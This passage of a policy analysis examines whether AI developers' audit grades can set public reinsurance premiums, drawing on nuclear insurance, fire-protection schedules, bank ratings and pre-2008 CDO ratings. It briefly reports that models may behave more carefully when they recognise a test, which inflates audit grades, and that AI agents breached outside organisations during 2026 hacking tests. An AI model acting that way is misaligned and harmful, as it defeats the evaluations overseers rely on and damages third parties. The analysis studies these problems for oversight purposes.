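A public reinsurer could use the same formula with the profit margin set to zero, but the accumulation loading would matter far more because the public layer pays mainly when losses accumulate. Trout and colleagues are least certain about that part of the formula.

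### How nuclear insurers grade plants

Nuclear insurance shows how this can work with few customers and rare disasters. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, is the only seller of nuclear liability cover in the United States. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the pool's engineers inspect insured plants partly to gather information for setting premiums. They also recommend improvements. The federal regulator and the industry's own monitoring body inspect the plants too.

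The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the site's base premium. Trout found that the factor tends to agree with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index. Trout and colleagues say that premiums can differ by up to about 40 percent depending on the engineers' findings, citing Gudgel's *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (2023), a history of the partnership between government, insurers and power companies.

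The savings are small compared with a reactor's revenue. A site with one reactor pays roughly $1 million a year for its liability policy, so a 40 percent difference is worth about $400,000. A large reactor sells around $300 million of electricity a year at $40 per megawatt-hour. A plant manager would accept a recommendation that costs $100,000 a year to save $400,000, but the premium alone would not persuade a company to shut a reactor for repairs.

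Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, provides most of the insurance for damage to the plants themselves. The industry's monitoring body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), sends teams to each plant about every two years and rates it from 1 (best) to 5. NEIL considers these ratings when it sets premiums. INPO and NEIL are separate organisations, but the same companies pay for both and have good reason to want accurate ratings.

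A poor rating can increase the amount a NEIL member may owe in a shortfall, as well as its annual premium. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*, NEIL can demand up to ten times a member's annual premium if it runs short of money, although it has never done so. In a hypothetical example, a member paying $7 million a year would owe up to $70 million, while one paying $5 million would owe up to $50 million.

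It is hard to know how much the premiums contribute to safety. INPO shares its ratings with the heads of the power companies, who don't want their peers to see them at the bottom of the list. A plant would probably work for a better rating even if the rating didn't affect its NEIL premium.

The nuclear industry's shared layer of liability cover is ungraded, with the same maximum charge for the best plant and the worst. According to the NRC, the federal regulator, each of 95 reactors can owe up to $158 million after a major accident. That comes to about $15 billion, more than the $13 billion that Trout and colleagues give.

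### Grades for fire departments and building codes

The Insurance Services Office, which supplies American insurers with data and standard forms, has a longer record of turning inspections into prices. It grades communities on their fire protection, using a schedule that descends from one published in 1915. A community can earn up to 105.5 points: 50 for the fire department, 40 for the water supply, 10 for emergency communications and 5.5 for prevention. The schedule deducts points if the fire department and water supply are badly unbalanced, because even a good crew can do little without water. The total puts the community in one of ten classes, and property insurers generally charge less in the better ones.

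A second schedule covers building codes. Inspectors collect over 1,200 pieces of data on how well a community adopts and enforces up-to-date codes. Trout and colleagues suggest a composite score of this kind for AI agents, based on the quality of guardrails and monitoring, stress-test results and the company's governance. The deduction for imbalance would be worth copying, so that a developer that is very good at finding dangerous behaviour but can't shut a model down doesn't get an average grade.

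Trout and colleagues argue that the discounts exist "because the schedules work", and cite a National Institute of Building Sciences estimate that adopting updated building codes brings $11 of benefit for every $1 of cost. The estimate is good evidence for the codes, but it doesn't show that the grades or the discounts led communities to adopt them, since a town might have done so anyway after a bad storm.

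These schedules also give the discount to someone other than the party that earns the grade. For example, a town pays for a new fire engine, and its homeowners and businesses pay less for insurance. The town benefits only if voters notice the saving and credit the council.

### Two public schemes without grades

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal government charged nuclear power companies an indemnity fee that did not depend on how carefully they ran their reactors. It calculated the fee by multiplying a reactor's maximum power by fixed amounts. At the standard early rate of $30 per megawatt of heat, a company paid $90,000 a year for a 3,000-megawatt reactor, however many maintenance staff it employed. As Trout points out in his 2024 paper, the fee could have influenced only how large a reactor companies chose to build.

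The American terrorism insurance programme charges nothing in advance. After a certified attack, the government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20 percent of the insurer's annual premiums in the covered lines. It can later recover some of the money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies in general. A building owner who paid for barriers and guards would then pay the same percentage as one who did nothing.

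### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The most relevant evidence on replacing a flat public scheme with risk-based prices comes from petrol stations. American law requires the owners of underground fuel tanks to show they can pay to clean up a leak. In the late 1980s and 1990s most states set up public funds to provide this cover, often financed by a small charge on each gallon of fuel. A station with an old steel tank typically paid no more than one with a modern tank. In 1995 Michigan's fund ran out of money and stopped accepting new claims. Owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak.

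In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared 14 years of leaks at individual sites in Michigan, which switched from a public cleanup fund to private insurance, with leaks in parts of the Midwest that kept a public fund. They estimate that the switch reduced the number of leaks by more than 20 percent, avoiding more than 3,000 leaks and over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm over eight years. They conclude that leaks fell mainly because private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

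Other factors could have affected the result. Federal rules gave all owners until December 1998 to upgrade, replace or close old tanks. The comparison with other places removes the effect of that deadline only if owners there would have responded to it at the same pace. Reporting could also have changed, because owners have a strong reason to report a leak when a public fund will pay for the cleanup, but less reason when a claim might lead to a higher premium or a cancelled policy. Some of the apparent drop in leaks may therefore be a drop in reporting. On the other hand, owners usually have to test the soil when they close a tank, so the rush to close old tanks would have uncovered some previously unknown leaks.

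Private insurers can also refuse to cover a tank, so the study doesn't separate the effect of a price from the effect of a gate. Some owners probably left the business, which also prevents leaks. The study is still much better evidence than the nuclear record because it compares places with and without risk-based prices.

The tank insurers had advantages that an AI reinsurer would lack. They knew that old steel tanks corrode, and they could learn from thousands of leaks. Their premiums were also a noticeable expense for a small business, and tank owners received the bills themselves.

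### When the bill goes to someone else

Under reinsurance, the public reinsurer bills the ceding insurer, so the developer benefits from a better grade only if the insurer passes on the discount. If the insurer passes on half of it, a slope of $8 million becomes $4 million for the developer, and the net gain falls from $480 million to $360 million. If the insurer passes on less than about 65 percent, an exact gate at 60 would do better than the graded premium.

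If each point of audit grade saves the insurer $8 million, it has a reason to offer the developer part of that saving in return for a better grade. With several insurers competing for the developer's business, most of the saving should reach the developer. An insurer with no competitors would keep more. In the example, its most profitable offer is $4 million a point, because a higher offer would lead the developer to improve its grade further but leave the insurer too little profit on each point.

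An insurer may also treat the cost of reinsurance as overhead and spread it across all its customers, or it may have sold the developer a three-year policy at a fixed price. The industry mutual that Trout and colleagues propose could have the same problem. If five developers owned a mutual and shared its reinsurance bill equally, a developer that saved the mutual $8 million would receive only $1.6 million of the savings. If developers received only that one-fifth share, A and B would together produce a net gain of about $173 million.

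Trout's 2024 proposal avoids the problem because it leaves out private insurers. A scheme that keeps them could instead pay the discount directly to the developer. The ceding insurer would then pay the same amount whatever the developer's grade, so it would lose part of its reason to encourage safety, though it would still have a stake in the losses below the public layer.

### A surcharge on catastrophe bonds

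A developer could also bypass insurers by issuing a catastrophe bond, like those used for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. They receive a yearly payment called a coupon, and if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses.

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds of this kind for AI disasters. Each developer would pay a coupon made up of a base rate and a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent assessment of its safety practices. A safer developer would pay a smaller surcharge. The index would work much like an audit grade. Because the developer pays the coupon, no insurer could keep the discount.

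Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year, and would want a coupon that covers this loss plus four to six times as much for taking a poorly understood risk. The coupon would therefore be 10 to 14 percent of the money invested. They think a leading developer might pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would pay $50 million, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They expect the market to grow into the billions, especially if regulators make the bonds compulsory.

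At the start, each developer would have only about $70 million to $100 million of cover, not far above the $50 million limits that some private AI insurers already offer. The bonds could fill a gap below the public layer but could not replace it. Investors may also be wary because an AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset that risk by betting against those shares, but this would make the bonds more complicated to own.

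The trigger for an AI reinsurance payout is harder to define than one for hurricane cover, which can use wind speed. Using a court judgment as the trigger would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would allow quick payment but might not match the harm done. A trigger based on total industry losses would avoid disputes over who was responsible, but careful developers would lose cover because of careless ones. Reti and Weil suggest combining methods, for instance by setting money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

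Trout and colleagues are less hopeful about catastrophe bonds. Investors know much less than developers about the risk, so somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it. The bonds also supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber market, partly because investors must put up the whole amount in advance. Reti has a commercial interest in the question, as AIUC does, because he runs a start-up that measures AI risk.

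### Small discounts and large companies

A discount large enough to change a petrol station's plans may hardly matter to a leading AI developer. Trout and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $47 billion, and it has grown since. In a 2025 paper, Trout estimated from conversations with insurers that catastrophe cover for AI developers would cost 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He doubts that private insurers would offer much more than $500 million of cover, and would like the law to require at least about $2 billion.

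The table uses the upper end of his price range and the assumption that a bad grade adds 40 percent of the premium compared with a good one, which is about the largest difference in nuclear insurance. The last row uses the base premium from the invented example.

| Type of cover | Yearly premium, $m | Difference between a good and a bad grade, $m | Share of $47 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
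| Catastrophe bond (Reti and Weil) | 10 | 4 | 0.01% |
| $500 million limit at 10% | 50 | 20 | 0.04% |
| $2 billion limit at 10% | 200 | 80 | 0.17% |
| Public cover for A or B (invented) | 800 | 320 | 0.68% |

The incentive could still work even though these percentages are small. A well-run company will spend $3 million on a safeguard to save $4 million, however large its revenue. Large companies employ people to find savings of that size, and a better security system or a bigger monitoring team could easily save more than it costs.

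The discount is a much weaker incentive when safety means delaying a release. If a new model would raise a developer's annual revenue of $47 billion by 5 percent, each day of delay would cost about $6.4 million in sales. A $4 million discount would cover the lost sales from about 15 hours of extra testing, an $80 million discount about 12 days, and a $320 million discount about 50 days. These figures overstate the cost of waiting, since sales are not profit and some customers would buy later. But a developer racing a competitor may also fear losing those customers for good.

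To show that developers could afford the bonds, Reti and Weil compare their $10 million premium with the hundreds of millions that the leading developers already spend each year on safety research and compliance. The comparison also suggests that a surcharge of a few million dollars would have little influence on a safety budget of that size.

A discount for good audit grades matters only if the reinsurer charges a premium near the expected loss. It may be tempted to charge much less, because a low fee is easier to get through Congress. If it sold $50 billion of cover for 0.1 percent a year, the premium would be $50 million, and a 40 percent difference between good and bad grades would be worth only $20 million to the developer.

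## Whether grades can be trusted without a loss history

In the invented example, the public reinsurer charges Developer A $560 million a year and Developer B $880 million because their audit grades are 80 and 40. B could fairly ask how the reinsurer knows that 40 points are worth $320 million. A car insurer would point to millions of past claims. No AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so the reinsurer needs another justification, and how strong it must be depends on how the reinsurer uses the grades.

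### Agreement, ranking and size

People who call an audit grade accurate can mean any of three things. They may mean that two auditors who examine the same developer separately would give it about the same grade, or that developers with higher grades are less likely to cause a catastrophe. The most demanding meaning is that each difference in grade corresponds to a known difference in risk, such as $8 million less in expected losses for every point.

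Auditors can agree on grades that don't rank developers correctly by safety. If they graded developers by the length of their safety policies, they would agree almost perfectly and learn very little about safety. Even grades that rank developers correctly may not show how much safer one is than another. A developer with a grade of 80 could be slightly safer than one with a grade of 40, or ten times safer.

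A pass-fail gate needs agreement and ranking only near the threshold. If the threshold is 60, developers that pass have to be safer than those that fail, but a developer graded 90 need not be safer than one graded 70. Choosing the threshold also requires an estimate of size, though a rough one is enough if the reinsurer errs on the low side. A graded premium needs agreement, ranking and size at every grade a developer might get.

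Overestimating how much a point saves the public does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the reinsurer takes $8 million off the premium for each point, as before, but a point really saves the public only $4 million. A still raises its score to 80 and B to 40, and together they spend $480 million a year to save the public $480 million, for no net gain. If a point instead saves $16 million, the same $8 million slope still produces 83 percent of the best possible gain.

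### Waiting for catastrophes

Suppose well-graded developers each have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and poorly graded ones a 2 percent chance. A fourfold difference would justify a large difference in price, and the reinsurer would like to confirm it from experience. Statisticians often ask for a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time and detects a real difference 80 percent of the time. Each group then needs roughly this many developer-years, meaning one developer observed for one year:

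(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly chances of a catastrophe, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. The test needs about 860 developer-years in each group. With five developers per group, it would take more than 170 years, and about 21 catastrophes would happen in that time.

A shorter record provides almost no evidence about whether the grades work. Suppose the reinsurer thinks it equally likely that the grades work as described or that they are meaningless and every developer has the same 1.25 percent annual chance of a catastrophe. It watches five well-graded and five poorly graded developers for ten years. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 28 percent in either case, so a decade without one would leave the reinsurer's confidence in the grades at 50 percent. One catastrophe at a poorly graded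 developer would raise it to only about 62 percent.

The calculation also assumes that developers and grades stay the same for the whole period. But a catastrophe from ten years ago would be weak evidence about a current model, even if the developer had the same name.

### Counting near misses

When disasters are too rare to provide enough data, the usual approach is to count precursors, which are more frequent lesser events or near misses that could have led to a catastrophe. If well-graded developers have 0.5 precursors a year and poorly graded ones have 2, a similar formula requires about 9 developer-years of data per group to detect the difference. Five developers in each group would accumulate that in under two years.

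The test takes so little time because it relies on precursors predicting catastrophes equally well in both groups, with one in a hundred becoming a catastrophe. But good audits might prevent minor mishaps without addressing the causes of the worst ones. If 4 percent of the well-graded developers' precursors became catastrophes, their yearly risk would be 2 percent, the same as the other developers'. The grades would still look excellent when judged by precursor counts, and only actual catastrophes could show that they were wrong.

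The longest-running example is the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which began in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Nuclear plant operators report faults and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts estimate how close each one came to damaging a reactor core. A fault that lasts for some time counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. In 2024, according to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), analysts received 165 reports, dropped 141 after a first look, studied the other 24 and classed nine as precursors. An inspection identified a tenth precursor.

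The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, fewer than one per reactor. If they had occurred at random, an average reactor would have had an almost 50% chance of having none in that decade, so a clean record is weak evidence about a single plant's safety. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme's main aim from the start was to measure the combined risk from all operating plants rather than the risk from individual ones.

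The South Texas Project shows the problem with grading a plant by its precursor count. It had one precursor on record before 2024, from 1993, and then three between May and October 2024. A premium tied to the count would have stayed low for three decades and then risen sharply, though the plant's safety probably changed much less. Clustering also weakens the statistics. If AI precursors always came in threes, the test above would need about 26 developer-years per group instead of 9.

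Precursors also differ greatly in seriousness. Two of the 74, both cases in which a plant lost its outside power supply, account for about 65 percent of the total risk that Hunter reports. Counting all 74 equally understates the importance of those two, but weighting them properly requires a model of how each event could have led to an accident.

### Models of how disasters happen

A fault tree is a model of this kind. Engineers start from the disaster and work backwards through every combination of failures that could cause it, then estimate how often each part fails. Suppose an AI model could do catastrophic damage only if a filter, a monitoring system and an emergency shutdown all failed, and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail one time in a million.

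The safeguards may not fail independently. If one shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, accounts for 5 percent of each safeguard's failures and disables all three, they fail together about once in 2,000 times. The disaster is then 500 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

Nuclear power had a disagreement of this sort. In 1975 a government-commissioned study led by Norman Rasmussen used fault trees to estimate one serious accident per 20,000 reactor-years. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were assuming about one per 400. According to Trout (2025), a 1992 check against the accident record found the insurers closer to the truth. This is encouraging for insurers, who also had almost no losses to go on. But the comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen, because Three Mile Island happened between the two studies. Insurers also add a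 margin for uncertainty, so they may have been closer partly because they were cautious.

The insurers' success was also in estimating the risk of the average reactor. Trout finds the same pattern in cyber insurance, where premiums have comfortably covered claims in most years, even in 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks struck. He notes that this is little evidence that insurers price each customer correctly. An AI reinsurer could get the industry's total risk about right and still not know whether customers graded A are safer than those graded B.

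No fault tree includes a failure that nobody has thought of. After reviewing several kinds of catastrophe, Trout concludes that insurers price the risks they recognise fairly well and those they don't very badly. Life insurers, which plan for epidemics, came through Covid-19 reasonably well. Cyber insurers lost money because criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home, which the insurers' models had left out. Before September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of terrorism cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. An AI audit has the same weakness, because a developer can score 95 on a checklist that omits the failure that later occurs.

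### Testing the auditors

The reinsurer can at least measure agreement directly, with the same blind repeat audits that help it detect nudged scores. Across several developers, the correlation between the first and second grades estimates their reliability, the share of the variation in grades that reflects real differences in safety. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals

(spread of true scores)² ÷ [(spread of true scores)² + (audit error)²]

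with both spreads measured as standard deviations. If audit error has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in earlier examples, and developers' true scores also vary by 5 points, reliability is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5. If their true scores vary by 20 points, the same auditors reach a reliability of 0.94. Auditors of equal skill will therefore look much less reliable in an industry where the developers are all similar.

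With only eight developers, the estimate of reliability will be imprecise. If the true reliability is 0.5, the correlation across eight pairs of audits could easily fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.9. Even if both audit teams agree perfectly, they could have the same training and miss the same problems.

Planted faults can reveal some of what both teams miss. With the consent of a few senior managers, the reinsurer hides known faults in the developer's systems, such as a working login for a fictional former employee or a switched-off alarm, and counts how many the auditors find. Suppose they find 14 of 20 planted faults (70 percent) and 21 real ones. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, there are about 30 real faults, and the auditors missed about nine. With only 20 planted faults, the real total could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 46.

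Planting faults to see whether auditors find them only tests for the faults that people think to plant. They will tend to choose faults that auditors already know about, so the detection rate will probably overstate how well auditors find real ones. Planting a serious fault in a system that customers are using would be reckless, so the most important safeguards would need to be tested on isolated copies.

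Neither method establishes that a higher grade means a lower chance of catastrophe, but both can expose unreliable grades without waiting for losses. If two teams regularly disagree by 20 points, or miss most planted faults, the reinsurer should not base a price on their grades.

### Asking experts

To link grades to catastrophes, the reinsurer could ask each expert privately how much a practice reduces the chance of a disaster, share the answers and reasons with the group, and then ask again. It could give more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers, such as how many security incidents developers reported last year. But someone who is good at predicting common incidents isn't necessarily good at predicting catastrophes.

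The Bayesian Truth Serum, the survey method that Trout proposed in 2024, can score experts without known answers because it rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 percent of the experts say that a type of model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the group's average prediction was 15 percent. The basic score for that answer is the base-2 logarithm of 30 ÷ 15, which is 1. The other answer scores about −0.3, because 70 percent gave it and the group predicted 85 percent. An expert can't easily raise this score by giving the answer that most people are expected to give.

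Trout acknowledges that developers have an interest in low estimates, and suggests making most respondents independent experts or increasing the payments until honesty pays better. He would deter collusion among participants with heavy fines and modest rewards for whistleblowers. He would also bar participants from surveying experts just before the official survey, because they could then predict the answers without using any knowledge of their own. He says studies so far fit the theory, but more tests are needed.

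More basically, the method rewards honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong. Before 2001 an honest survey of American insurers would probably have found little concern about terrorism. Trout's sample question also asks for the chance of disaster from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. The answers would help the reinsurer set a base price for a type of model but wouldn't show how much safer grade A is than grade B. The survey would have to ask about particular safety practices to show that, and outside experts rarely know how well a developer carries them out.

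### Putting a price on a scenario

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose borrowing a method from the American terrorism insurance programme. Every year the Treasury Department describes an imaginary attack in detail and has insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation has been compulsory for all but small insurers since 2017, and at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. Running the whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

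Scenario exercises can show how bad a catastrophe could be with little new work, because insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a week-long cloud outage, whether a terrorist or an AI agent caused it. Carpenter and colleagues also think that repeating the exercise would build expertise in government and industry, but they concede that an AI catastrophe could spread much further than the attacks in past scenarios.

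Insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the discipline of underwriting would play down the least plausible disasters and calm exaggerated fears about AI. That seems unlikely, because officials choose the scenario before any insurer sees it.

A single loss total for the whole industry also doesn't show how much an audit grade is worth. A reinsurer could get a better estimate by asking insurers to price the same scenario with and without a working safeguard. Suppose they estimate that a runaway cyberattack would cost $12 billion if the developer could shut its model down within an hour, and $30 billion if that took a week. If such an attack has a 0.5 percent chance each year, fast shutdown saves $90 million a year in expected losses. If the chance is 0.05 percent, it saves $9 million. So even if insurers agreed on how much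 loss the safeguard would prevent in an attack, its value in the premium would still be uncertain by a factor of ten.

### How well bank examiners' ratings predicted failure

American bank examiners rate each bank from 1, the best, to 5. This was long called the CAMEL rating, after its five components: capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. Enough banks failed in the late 1980s to test the ratings against outcomes. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, took the ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 and found that 244 of the banks failed between April 1988 and March 1990. They compared the ratings with a statistical model based on seven ratios from the banks' public accounts.

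The table shows the share of all failures that occurred among the 10 percent of banks with the worst ratings, and among the 10 percent with the highest risk of failure according to the model. A random 10 percent of banks would contain, on average, 10 percent of the failures.

| Age of the examiners' rating at the end of 1987 | Banks | Failures in the worst-rated tenth | Failures in the model's worst tenth |
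|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter only | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| All ratings | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| Only ratings from 1986 or earlier | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings ranked banks very well, which is the best evidence here that inspectors' grades can be informative, but they lost much of their value within a year. The published version of the study, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), finds that ratings become noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter. Age may not explain the whole difference between fresh and old ratings, because examiners generally visit troubled banks more often, so the banks with old ratings had probably looked healthy when last examined. But the model identified nearly all the failures among those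 banks, so there were detectable warning signs.

An AI developer's risks can change faster than a bank's, since a new model can alter them overnight. If a bank's rating goes stale in six to nine months, a yearly AI audit grade could be out of date for much of the year. The obvious remedy is to track indicators between audits, as bank supervisors track accounts. For AI, these might be how often safeguards block requests or how many security staff have left.

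But the reinsurer couldn't build the same kind of model. Cole and Gunther say that such models typically need 50 to 100 failures to forecast accurately, and even American banking had only 11 failures in 1994. They also say the model depended on examiners, who had improved the accounts it used by making banks admit their losses.

The study supports using the ratings to rank banks by risk, but it doesn't establish how much the risk differs between ratings. The ratings have only five levels, and regulators never designed them to measure the probability of failure. A reinsurer could use them to decide which banks to inspect first, but not to set the premium for a bank rated 2 at half that for a bank rated 4.

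### Top grades before 2008

Credit rating agencies before the financial crisis had a problem closer to the one an AI reinsurer would face. Banks packed debts, often from risky new kinds of mortgage, into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, and rating agencies usually gave it their best grade, AAA. The agencies had little data on how these mortgages would perform when house prices fell, so they relied on models and judgment.

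Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its own main model supported. In their working paper, the average excess was 12.1 percent. The CDOs that received larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. The agency's judgment seems to have made these ratings less accurate, although judgment can improve on a model that omits something important.

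Graders' incentives probably affected the ratings of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares two departments of the same agency. The department that issued new ratings had different financial incentives from the one that monitored existing ratings, and it made more favourable assumptions. The CDOs with the more favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. An AI reinsurer could run a similar check without waiting for any losses, by having a separate team regrade a sample of developers and checking whether its grades tend to be higher or lower than the originals.

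Agreement between agencies didn't make ratings more reliable either. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, another study of CDOs, found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one of the two ratings, even though investors paid more for the tranches with both. Each agency adjusted its ratings upwards when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. Two AI auditors competing for the same clients might likewise agree on a high grade because one had matched the other's leniency.

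Ratings issued without a loss record may still rank risk to some extent, even if many are later downgraded. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of them had been rated AAA. But more than half of the securities of this type that Moody's rated were AAA. If the two shares are comparable, AAA tranches were downgraded less often than the rest.

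Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA-rated ordinary mortgage-backed securities, which are simpler than CDOs, "did ok" on average. The NBER's summary of their work, *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*, puts total losses up to 2013 on the securities they studied at about 6.5 percent of their value before the crisis. Ratings were probably worst for the newest and most complex products, and where they depended most on judgment. AI audits would at first be new, complex and heavily dependent on judgment.

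### The grades that AI developers have now

The best-known grades for AI developers come from the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. A panel of independent experts gives each company letter grades, based mainly on public documents and a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest overall grade, a C+, and several of the eight companies had a D.

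The index can embarrass companies into doing better, but a reinsurer couldn't use it to set premiums. Experts who read the same documents will tend to agree on a grade even if the documents are inaccurate. The index also gives credit for sharing information, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more about practices it already has. Nobody has estimated how much less likely a C+ company is to cause a catastrophe than a D company, and the institute doesn't claim to know.

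An audit with access to a company's internal records could do better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes four assurance levels, from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the developer. A high assurance level means that the auditors checked thoroughly, and a thorough audit can find that a company is dangerous. The reinsurer would therefore need two numbers from each audit, one for the developer's safety and one for how much to trust that safety rating.

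Grades could also be too high if models behave more carefully when they recognise a test. Repeat audits would agree closely but would not reveal the error, because every audit team would see the same careful behaviour. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. Auditors could check for this problem by comparing test results with monitoring data from real use, but most outside auditors don't yet have the access this requires.

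### The 2026 incidents as data

In 2026, several incidents looked like the first real AI precursors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

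The two companies with the best Safety Index grades had the most conspicuous failures among these incidents, but that does not mean the grades are in the wrong order. Both companies build some of the most capable models and test them heavily for dangerous skills, so they have more chances for a test to go wrong. Both also published accounts of what happened. A company that has disclosed nothing may be safer, may run fewer tests, or may have had failures that it has not noticed.

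Differences in testing volume and detection can make incident counts misleading. Suppose Developer A reports six incidents in a year and Developer B reports two. A ran 6,000 high-risk tests and detects 90 percent of its incidents, while B ran 1,000 and detects 40 percent. A's true rate is then about 1.1 incidents per 1,000 tests, and B's is 5. B reported a third as many incidents but has more than four times A's true rate. The reinsurer would need to know how many tests each developer ran and what share of its incidents it detected, and developers don't routinely publish either.

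Even counting the incidents is difficult. An attack by 700 agents could count as one precursor or many. Anthropic's three breaches might be three precursors, or one if the same faulty test setup caused them all. The nuclear programme settles such questions with written rules and a model of how a reactor fails. No comparable model exists for AI, so nobody can say whether the attack on Hugging Face came close to a catastrophe or was a crime with little chance of growing into one.

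Better incident reporting would help. CSIS proposes an incident database modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and others report mistakes in confidence. Trout and colleagues would combine compulsory disclosure of severe incidents with voluntary, anonymous reports of the rest. Anonymity encourages people to report, but it removes the developer's name, which the reinsurer needs to check a grade. Only the compulsory reports could be used to check grades, and they would cover the fewest events.

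If each reported incident raised a developer's premium, the developer would save money by running fewer dangerous tests and looking less hard for breaches. For the first few years, incidents are probably more useful for finding checks missing from the audit than for comparing developers. One such check could be whether every test of hacking skills is cut off from the internet.

### How far a price should follow a grade

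Suppose the average grade is 60, reliability is 0.5 and a developer scores 80. Some of its 20 extra points probably reflect good safety practices and some reflect luck. The best estimate of its true score is

average + reliability × (grade − average)

which gives 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls every estimate towards the average. Actuaries do something similar when they give a small firm's claims record only partial weight.

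If the premium is meant to match each developer's expected losses, it should change by only half as much as the grade implies, or $4 million per point instead of $8 million. At $8 million per point, the developer graded 80 would pay $80 million a year too little on average, and one graded 40 would pay $80 million too much. In a voluntary scheme, the developer graded 40 might reasonably leave.

If the purpose is to reward care, random error in audit grades is no reason to make premiums vary less steeply with them, because the errors cancel out on average. Halving the slope would reduce the scheme's net gain by a quarter. The reinsurer has to choose whether to set the slope to charge fairly for risk or to reward effort properly.

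Repeat audits make this choice easier. If their errors are independent, averaging two audits raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and the fair slope to $5.3 million, and averaging four raises reliability to 0.8 and the fair slope to $6.4 million.

### When developers can game the grade

Shrinking the slope does help when developers can buy points without becoming safer, for example by training staff to answer auditors' questions well or tuning a model to the known tests. Suppose B can buy gamed points as well as real ones, and that money spent on gaming is wasted. B's real points still cost 0.1 s², in millions of dollars. The table shows the net gain from B under three slopes. In the middle column, gamed points cost three times as much as the same number of real points, and in the last column they cost the same.

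| Premium slope, $m a point (invented) | Net gain if gaming is impossible, $m | If gaming costs three times as much, $m | If gaming costs the same, $m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 107 | 0 |
| 6 | 150 | 120 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 107 | 80 |

When gaming costs the same as safety and the slope is $8 million, B gains 40 real points and 40 fake ones, so its grade is 80 but its true score is 40. The $160 million it spends on fake points cancels out the whole benefit of the real ones. The best slope here is $4 million. In general, a developer's best slope is the value of a real point multiplied by the share of its gained points that are real. If three-quarters are real, as in the middle column, the slope should be $6 million.

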